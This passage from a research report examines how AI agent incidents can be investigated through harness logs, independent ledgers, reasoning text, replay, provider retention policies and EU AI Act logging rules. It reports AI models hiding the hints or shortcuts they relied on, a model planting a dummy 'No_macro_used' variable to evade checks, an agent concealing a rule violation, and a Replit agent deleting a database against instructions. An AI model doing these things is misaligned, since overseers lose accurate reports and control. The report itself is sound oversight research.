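Some proposals for recording what agents do acknowledge the gap in the third row. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *HANSARD* (2026) would have separate observers number the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so that a missing number would reveal an omission. This method works only on channels that somebody observes.

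In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a request from an agent issues a receipt for it. If there are no receipts, the agent's owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted through services outside the scheme. A service could also collude with the agent's operator and issue false receipts.

### Records that only the harness writes

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them for programming, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. In all 16, only the harness wrote the records. Three kept an append-only log, and one of these logs had a checksum, which the harness itself computed.

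A language model made these assessments and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company gave the same assessment in 15 of the 16 cases and partial credit in the other. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, which excluded Claude Code. A company can also add its own independent record, so the audit does not show that every company using these frameworks lacks one.

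Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to a harness called aider and making the harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a claim the model had never made, that every test had passed. All 28 falsified records passed the hash chain's verification.

Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It handles some calls with invalid arguments the same way. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records were missing tool calls.

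Everything in those records was true and in order, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap. The omissions could matter in a dispute if, for example, a model asked to delete a customer's account and the harness refused, because the log would not show the attempt. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

### Whether readers notice a false record

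Dai and colleagues also tested how well readers could judge a record. Five harnesses ran 14 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs of up to seven minutes each. Three models then read the records, along with the output of a test that failed before the run and the final code changes. They had to identify the bug the agent was trying to fix, not the agent's own faulty steps.

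The researchers also altered 115 records by removing, changing or adding one item, and showed readers the altered and genuine versions in separate sessions.

| Reader | Named the fault | Noticed an altered record | Wrongly called a genuine record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

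The records clearly helped models find the fault, since models that saw only the final code identified it in at most 17% of runs. But the best-performing model, Claude Sonnet 5, detected only about half of the altered records. Gemini detected more, but only because it also flagged so many genuine ones.

The researchers made the alterations hard to spot by revising their method until a model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably choose the altered one. Clumsier tampering would probably be easier to notice.

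The wording of an investigator's question also affects whether a model points out a false record. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 that contained the invented statement about the tests, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted that statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A company that asks a model to summarise an incident could therefore get a summary that includes a false claim.

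Omissions were harder to recognise under either wording. On the direct question, Claude Sonnet 5 objected to seven of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also to five of 13 honest ones. A more capable model might do better if the omission leaves some clue. If it leaves none, no reader can detect it from the record alone, by Zhao's proof.

The models also had to label each passage they cited by whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported it. The share they labelled as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points too high.

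### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness, a ledger of every exchange with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented or changed.

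The most convincing test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, and the researchers set the rules for the comparison before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in some of those records, but SWE-agent really had dropped them.

An earlier test shows why setting the rules before testing matters. The program found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. Most of these false alarms came from a tool's final output, which the harness records but never sends back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for these cases, only one false alarm remained. The rules therefore already suited these harnesses by the time of the GPT-5.5 test, and an unfamiliar product might produce more false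 alarms at first.

A record of the exchanges with the model is not enough by itself. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false result. But the ledger had also logged the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

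The researchers also tested the comparison against a model that knew the rules and tried to add false passages to the records. Of these passages, 35 got through by repeating a genuine sentence. The researchers changed one line of the program so that each sentence in the ledger could match only one in the record, and the program caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

Whoever runs the ledger could still rewrite it. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. A customer with a zero data retention agreement could not run this check, because the provider would not store the calls.

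These results come from short programming tasks in a sandbox where all network traffic had to pass through the ledger's recorder. A company's agent may also act through email, databases and other firms' services, and a ledger can't show actions taken through channels it doesn't cover. Even within the sandbox, the ledger recorded only the exit code for a tool's final output, so it could miss a change to the output's text.

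Zhao assumes that the independent writer is accurate, which may also be untrue in practice. Even when a record is accurate, people can search it incorrectly, as Fujitsu's staff did with the archive for Apex Corner.

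## Experiments: reasoning text and replay as evidence

Two shortcuts might seem to save the effort of keeping a full trace and an independent record of each run. An investigator could read the reasoning text, which the model wrote while working towards its answer, or replay the run by giving the same system the recorded inputs again. At the opticians, the reasoning text might contain the sentence "same surname and address, so this is a duplicate". That would answer the daughter's "why" question, provided it was the real reason.

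### Testing reasoning text with planted hints

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) puts this in causal terms, saying that the prompt should affect the answer through the written reasoning. If a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same, a reader can't see the hint's influence.

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint. Because they planted the hint, they know one thing that influenced the answer, which an investigator of a real incident usually doesn't know.

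In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (early 2025), Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Anthropic got lower figures in its own tests that year, with 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The texts that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is complete.

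Anthropic also trained models to exploit hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models used the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios their written reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The reasoning often gave a made-up justification for the wrong answer. Anthropic cautioned that the models could answer these questions without writing out their reasoning, and that on harder tasks they might have to mention what they relied on.

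*Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Averaged over five kinds of hint, the share of faithful texts ranged from 39.8% to 74.6%, depending on the model. The kind of hint mattered as much as the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of hints about grading but only 24.2% of those that appealed to its tendency to agree with the user. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 67%, compared with 39% and 59% in two other studies. A court therefore can't treat any one of these figures as the general reliability of reasoning text.

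### Influences that arrive through a tool

The information that misleads an agent often comes from a tool, such as the search that the opticians' agent ran. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this situation. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a clue to the user's views. The clue appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

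The researchers then checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue to those views came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the views.

These rates cover only answers that followed the clue. To find how often a model followed the clue without recording the decision in its reasoning, Gema and colleagues multiplied the share of answers that followed the clue by the share of those that left the decision out. If half the answers follow the clue and 60% of these record the decision, 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the clue without recording the decision. The share of such answers was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools.

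A company can't reliably correct this with an instruction. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source reduced the difference between tools and messages for seven models and increased it for four. For four of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because the models more often followed clues in the user's message without saying so.

Reasoning text can also be unfaithful when no clues have been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work showing that frontier models sometimes answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" In its own experiments, some reasoning texts gave no false reason but left out an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted the action from them.

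### A training run that penalised reasoning

Training can make reasoning text less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and unintentionally applied the penalty to its reasoning text as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

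A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The 61% refers to the frequency of words related to such shortcuts, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by as much, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who searched the reasoning text for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

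In a dispute, the evidential value of clean reasoning text, meaning text that mentions no shortcut, therefore depends on how the developer trained the model. Suppose other evidence leaves an investigator 50% sure that a model took a shortcut, and the model never mentions shortcuts it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, clean reasoning text lowers the probability to about 10%. If it leaves out 36.4%, the probability falls only to 27%. At 75%, the share of hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out, the probability is still 43%. A company that offers clean reasoning text in its defence should therefore also disclose, in the system card, whether training penalised the content of the model's reasoning text.

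Other parts of the trace may reveal what the reasoning text omits. According to the blogger akulakov, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task in which the model used macros when it was not supposed to. It then added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", which had no function in the program. A tool that translates the model's internal states into words described a trick to hide the intent from automatic checks, but the reasoning text contained no such description. The tool can be wrong, but anyone reading the code could find the variable.

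### Explanations requested afterwards

Unlike an explanation requested later, reasoning text from the run could have affected the model's action, because the model had that text available when it chose. The later explanation is a response to a new question, based on whatever part of the transcript the model still receives, and it may come from a newer version of the model.

If the shop manager asked the opticians' agent the next day why it had deleted account 4982, it might reply that the two accounts had the same date of birth. That would be a sensible reason to merge them, and it would sound convincing to anyone who hadn't read the trace, which would show that the dates of birth were never in the model's input. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is the same kind of evidence. An investigator can use such statements as hypotheses to test, but should not treat them as a witness's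 memory of the event.

### When reasoning text reveals the cause

Sometimes the reasoning text is the best evidence available. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case in which an agent from an official Google tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning text, the model identified the applicable rule and recognized that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user and reasoned about hiding it. A log of its actions would have shown only that it broke the rule. The reasoning text ruled out the innocent explanations that the model had overlooked the rule or never received it.

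The same kind of passage could have helped Jason Lemkin. If the Replit agent's reasoning text just before it deleted the database had mentioned his instruction not to change anything, that would have shown that the harness had not cut the instruction from the conversation.

There is also some statistical evidence for keeping the reasoning text. At the end of Google's faulty training run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. When Gema and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers had been tailored to the user, it did slightly better in every condition if it could read the reasoning text. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, benefited only when the clue was in the user's message.

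If the company can obtain more than a summary of the reasoning text, the main reason to keep it is that investigators can check the specific things it mentions, even though an omission proves little. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) passes on a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) reports that the lab is investing significantly in monitoring reasoning text, but also preparing for losing it as a reliable source.

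### Why the same input can give a different answer

Replay tests what the model does, so it doesn't depend on whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. But a model may respond differently when given the same input again.

The best-known reason a replay can differ from the original run is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. An engineer can turn off the random choice by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

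Answers can still vary because of batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on demand. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the total. For example, a computer can calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

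Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect in September 2025. The researchers sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

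This made the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement (about 60% longer than with the standard software). Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a deterministic mode based on this work for SGLang, a program that companies use to run models on their own servers.

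*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change answers. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

A deterministic mode helps with a dispute only if it was already on during the original run. Switching it on afterwards would make the replays match each other, but in the Feynman example the repeated answer might be any of the 80. If the temperature was above 0, the company must also have recorded the seed, the number that fixes the random choices.

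### Restoring the original conditions

An agent's surroundings change too. Web pages get new text, and an agent's own actions alter the databases it uses. If the opticians repeated the manager's request today, the search would find only account 4417, and the agent would have nothing to delete. To replay the original run, an engineer has to give the agent the recorded search result and stop the run before it deletes anything from the live database.

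Replaying an agent's run from a recorded trace works only as long as the agent repeats its original steps. If it asks for the customers' dates of birth this time, the trace won't contain them, and the engineer must get them from a backup. Replaying a conversation has a similar limit. An engineer can replay one of ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine, but can't reproduce what he would have written after a different reply.

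The model may also be unavailable. A company that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy, but a customer of a commercial provider depends on the provider to keep the old version available. Replay requires the exact input, model version, instructions and settings, so it can't replace a detailed log.

### Two hundred replays

With those records, an engineer can replay a decision many times and count the outcomes. Suppose the opticians' supplier still has the model version and reruns the 09:14:11 step, in which the agent decided to delete the account. The engineer makes 200 runs with the recorded input and 200 with each of three changes, each altering a single element. All the counts in this example are invented.

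| Input to the model | Runs that chose deletion |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| First names and dates of birth restored | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Instruction added to ask when unsure | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Different account numbers | 161 of 200 (80.5%) |

The first row shows that this input usually leads to the deletion. The last row is a control. Changing an irrelevant detail made almost no difference, so the drops in the middle rows did not happen merely because the input changed.

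Restoring the missing fields reduced the deletions from 164 to six. Even if those six would have happened with either input, the other 158, or 96%, depended on the missing fields. This is strong evidence of specific causation because it concerns the exact input that the agent received that morning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for this kind of rerun.

An instruction to ask when unsure would also have prevented most of the deletions, so the counts do not show who was at fault. The supplier could blame whoever wrote the instructions, and the opticians could blame the harness. A court would have to decide which change, to the instructions or to the harness, someone had a duty to make.

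Replay can also test the log. If none of 200 runs with the recorded input led to a deletion, the true deletion rate would probably be below about 1.5%. The original run might still have been a rare event, but the engineer should first check whether the log contains the input the model received and whether the same version is running.

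## Observation and surveys: what is recorded today and what it costs

The records needed to replay the decision to delete account 4982 may not last long. Under their default terms, OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep their copy of the input for about a month. Any longer-lasting record depends on what the firm and its suppliers chose to log before they knew of a dispute.

### Who holds which record

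When a firm runs an agent on another company's model, four parties each hold part of the record.

| Holder | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's inputs and outputs, and safety scores | Anything the harness dropped before calling the model |
| Firm or its supplier | The harness's log, the standing instructions and the approval settings | The full reasoning text |
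| Tool owner | The requests the tool received and the changes it made | The reason for each request |
| User | Whatever appeared on the screen | Everything that happened behind it |

At the opticians, the provider never received the first names and dates of birth, so a court that ordered it to hand over its copy would get the same shortened search result. The court could get the missing fields only from the database or its backup.

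OpenAI warns developers that when a model sends data to an outside tool server, that server's own retention policy applies. An agent that uses five outside services may therefore leave records that are kept for five different lengths of time. Users can also have information that nobody else has, such as which permissions they gave the agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share it voluntarily, as makers of other software do after a crash.

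### How long providers keep their copy

Firms usually use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. The next table combines information from OpenAI's API documentation and two Anthropic help pages, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Data | Default retention | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | 6 November 2026 |
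| OpenAI: responses stored by its Responses API | At least 30 days | 6 November 2026 |
| OpenAI: data stored by its agents service | Until the customer deletes them | 6 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: API inputs and outputs, most models | Deleted within 30 days | June 2026 |
| Anthropic: inputs and outputs, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days, then deleted | 24 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: content flagged as breaking its usage policy | Up to two years (safety scores up to seven) | June 2026 |

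Both companies keep data longer if the law requires it. Otherwise, the long retention periods mostly apply to misuse. Deleting the wrong customer's account is a mistake rather than a breach of Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic's classifiers would probably not flag the run, and Anthropic would delete its copy of the data on the normal schedule.

Whether a record survives depends as much on the choice of service as on the choice of provider. A supplier that built the opticians' agent on OpenAI's agents service might still have a record of the run years later, even if it never planned to keep one.

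### Zero data retention

In 2026 the two companies disagreed about whether customers of their most capable models could still have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no copy of the customer's data.

Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for such models on 9 June. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

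Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept because they had to tell their own customers about every company that stored their data, and some worked under rules about who may see legal or medical material. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention. It was testing a system that looks for patterns across stored interactions and reports to OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected risk.

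Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of data that customers can store in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic does not charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. As of 24 November, Anthropic was letting eligible customers use the Fable models for internal business applications with zero retention until the new system was ready.

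Customer-held storage could preserve evidence that would not exist under plain zero retention. It also avoids a second copy of sensitive data at the provider, which benefits a firm that handles eye-test results. But if the customer is under suspicion and can edit or delete the files, its copy is not an independent record. An investigator would then lack the kind of provider copy that Dai and colleagues used to check their ledger.

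Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may rule out a full investigation. They hope strict eligibility rules will at least reduce some incidents, such as misuse. Those rules would do little to help the daughter, because a reputable firm with an approved agreement could delete the wrong account just as easily.

A claim that no records exist still needs checking, because zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI's agents service is not eligible for it and may store data even when a customer has turned it on. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the agreement.

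### Reasoning text that the customer cannot read

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives API customers the model's full reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of 25 November 2026, says that customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent models return an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. As of 22 November, OpenAI also supplies summaries only on request. If it isn't storing the response, it returns the reasoning encrypted, so that the customer can send it back with the next request.

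In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports searching for the model's reasoning in the session files that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves on the user's computer, and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but none of the reasoning text.

Anthropic does this to prevent misuse, and OpenAI restricts the reuse of reasoning partly to stop distillation (training one model on another's output). But in a dispute, the supplier's own files might contain the sentence "same surname and address, so this is a duplicate" in a form that neither the supplier nor the daughter's lawyer can read. They would probably need Anthropic's cooperation to decrypt it.

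A summary is easier to get but weaker evidence. If the summary doesn't mention the missing first names, the model may not have mentioned them in its reasoning, or the second model may have left them out when summarizing. The supplier also has to request summaries before the run.

An investigator might be able to use the encrypted blocks to test whether a stored log still matches the original exchange. On its newest models, Anthropic checks each returned block against the conversation that preceded it. If somebody has changed the system prompt, the tool definitions or an earlier message, the block fails the check and the API can reject the request. Anthropic describes this as a rule for developers who continue a conversation, not as a way to verify logs. The test would work only while the model remained available.

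The same models accept only the default temperature, so an engineer cannot turn off the random choice of tokens for a replay and would have to count outcomes over many runs.

### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

The firm's own log can fill some of these gaps if it contains the messages. OpenTelemetry, the open standard for traces, defines names for the fields that describe model calls and agents. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* both have the status "Development", so they may still change. Software built on version 1.36.0 or earlier is supposed to keep its old format unless a developer chooses the new one, so two products that both follow OpenTelemetry can record the same run differently.

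Recording message content is optional. In a May guide, Greptime (2026) shows that one line of code is enough to start tracing calls to OpenAI's models, but that developers must explicitly enable capturing prompts and completions. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, describes the event that carries chat history, inputs and outputs as "Opt-In" and considers this a sensible default. Without message content, a trace typically contains the kind of operation, the model's name, the times and the number of tokens.

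That default protects people whose details appear in prompts, but it also leaves out what an investigator needs most. Zhu and Pu found that a model given only metadata can usually detect a failure but hardly ever find its origin. At the opticians it might not even detect the failure, because every tool call succeeded and nothing in a trace without content would suggest that the agent had deleted the wrong person's account.

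Turning on content capture solves only part of the problem, because the harness still writes the log, as it did in all 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited.

### The deleted account after 7, 30 and 180 days

The opticians' trace in the opening example included the messages. Suppose instead that the supplier had accepted the defaults and run the agent on Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API. The supplier deletes its traces after 90 days. The opticians keep database backups for 90 days and the database's deletion log for a year. Those three periods are invented, but the provider's retention period comes from Anthropic's documentation.

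| Record | Holder | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's input and output | Anthropic | Yes | Due for deletion | No |
| Readable summary of the reasoning | Nobody | No | No | No |
| Trace without message content | Supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Backup with both customers' first names | Opticians | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log entry for the deletion | Opticians | Yes | Yes | Yes |

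After a week, an investigator could still find what the harness had removed by comparing the shortened search result from Anthropic with the full accounts in the backup. After 180 days, the opticians could show that the agent's login had deleted account 4982 at 09:14, but not what information the agent had or why it chose that account.

The daughter came in some weeks after the deletion. If she came in week six, Anthropic had deleted its copy before anyone knew there was a problem. With zero data retention, that copy would never have existed.

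Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and the firms that deploy agents to store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other parts of the system. They would extend the initial storage period when an incident needs investigation, and set a longer one from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases through a user's accounts. An agent that can delete customer records seems similarly risky. Their list of what to store includes the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, which in this case would have preserved the daughter's details.

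They recognise that such logs are sensitive. Published incident reports would contain redacted versions, and only investigators could ask for the rest.

### How record-keeping changes organisations

Logs of an agent's work also record the people who use it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems about what happens when organisations keep records for accountability. They use "accountability capture" to mean organisations rearranging their work so that it produces suitable records.

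They recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They then invited those who reported working with algorithmic systems to take the full survey, until they had 100 responses, which came from 21 countries.

Most respondents described record-keeping as normal and useful. Eighty-seven percent said their organisation automatically recorded information about its systems, and only 15% thought it was failing to record something it should. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. One wrote that employees had become more careful when recording orders and customer details.

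But organisations also used the records to watch their staff. Of the respondents, 47% gave monitoring or improving staff performance as a purpose of the records, and 31% gave legal and regulatory compliance. Some respondents mentioned colleagues who had become depressed or less focused, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". At the opticians, a trace that helps the daughter would also show the shop manager's employer exactly what the manager asked for and when.

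Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Chappidi and colleagues list several ways people may do this, including entering information late, describing events favourably and falsifying records. They did not count how often each occurs, so it is unclear how many of the 23 respondents were describing falsification. The most specific account came from a respondent who had seen people change large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit. Such changes would be visible in a log that keeps every version but not in a database that keeps only current values.

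The survey is good evidence that these side effects occur, but weak evidence of how common they are. The respondents were paid volunteers from one website, most had no more than five years' experience, and nobody verified the organisations they reported on. Even with a random sample of 100, the true share could easily be eight points above or below the reported 23%. The questions also covered algorithmic systems in general, so the answers may not apply to AI agents.

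Some respondents worried about leaks to competitors, and 16% said their organisation had to record things it would rather not. Collecting everything just in case can also conflict with data protection principles, which require organisations to keep only what they need, for only as long as they need it. The technical burden varies, and Chappidi and colleagues cite earlier work in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes.

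Deleting data to protect privacy also has a drawback. For example, a British police force's face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This protected passers-by but made it harder to assess whether the system treated groups of people fairly.

### ChatGPT logs in the copyright cases

The conflict between evidence and privacy became public in a lawsuit unrelated to agents. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT can reproduce them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete.

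Deletion normally takes effect fairly quickly. Anthropic, for example, promises consumers in *How long do you store my data?* that it will remove a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, which would destroy the evidence.

OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy commitments to people with no connection to the case. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention. A user who tried to intervene called the order mass surveillance, but Wang disagreed because it only required a private company to keep data for a lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved.

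By then the publishers and OpenAI were arguing about how many ChatGPT conversations the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. The publishers wanted the whole sample so that they could measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

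In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing information that identified users. She reasoned that even conversations without any of the publishers' text were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She considered users sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identities and a court order restricting access. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He reasoned that the users, unlike people whose telephone calls the authorities had secretly recorded, had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

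The publishers have a strong argument for a large sample, because they allege a pattern, and a handful of chats chosen by the defendant could not show how common it is. The users' objection is also reasonable. Few of them could have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations, and removing a name does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described their job, illness and family in it.

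## Legal texts: what rules and standards require to be recorded

Judge Wang could order OpenAI to preserve its logs only because the publishers had already sued. A law can require a company to create a record before anyone knows of a dispute. The EU's AI Act will do this for some systems, but its logging duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and would not cover the opticians' agent.

### Logging and documentation under the AI Act

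Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Some have uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not list settling a dispute about one person's case as a purpose, though a log kept for monitoring may also help with that.

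Article 12 lists minimum contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Someone the police wrongly matched could use such a log to find out which image the system used and who checked the result. The list does not include images that produced no match, so a log with only the minimum contents could not show whether the system misses some groups more often than others.

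For every other high-risk system, the provider works out which events are relevant. As Zhao notes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months would be enough for a customer who complains within weeks, like the daughter at the opticians, but it would not have helped Lee Castleton, whose case came to judgment almost three years after the disputed transactions.

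Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control. This limits their effect on agents, because several companies each hold part of an agent's record. If a firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, the model's developer is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of that agent, so neither article requires the developer to keep its copy of the inputs and outputs. Article 25(4) may help, because it requires the agent's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

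Annex IV covers the technical documentation, which describes the system as a whole. It includes the system's intended purpose, versions, design, training data, tests and arrangements for human oversight. The only logs it requires are those of the provider's tests. Under Article 18, providers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, 20 times the minimum retention period for logs of its use. They keep it for the authorities, and an affected person has no general right to read it.

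The next table compares these duties with the right to an explanation in Article 86.

| Case question | Article 12 logs | Annex IV documentation | Article 86 explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | No | Its role in the decision |
| What information did it have? | Required only for biometric matches | Kinds of data | Only if it is a main element of the decision |
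| Which version, instructions and settings were in force? | Not expressly required | Describes versions, not which one ran | Not expressly required |
| Which step introduced the error? | Not expressly required | No | Not expressly required |
| Who authorised or reviewed the action? | Required only for biometric identification | Oversight arrangements in general | Perhaps whether a person was involved |

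### The new dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028. The main reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The wording of Article 12 did not change (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

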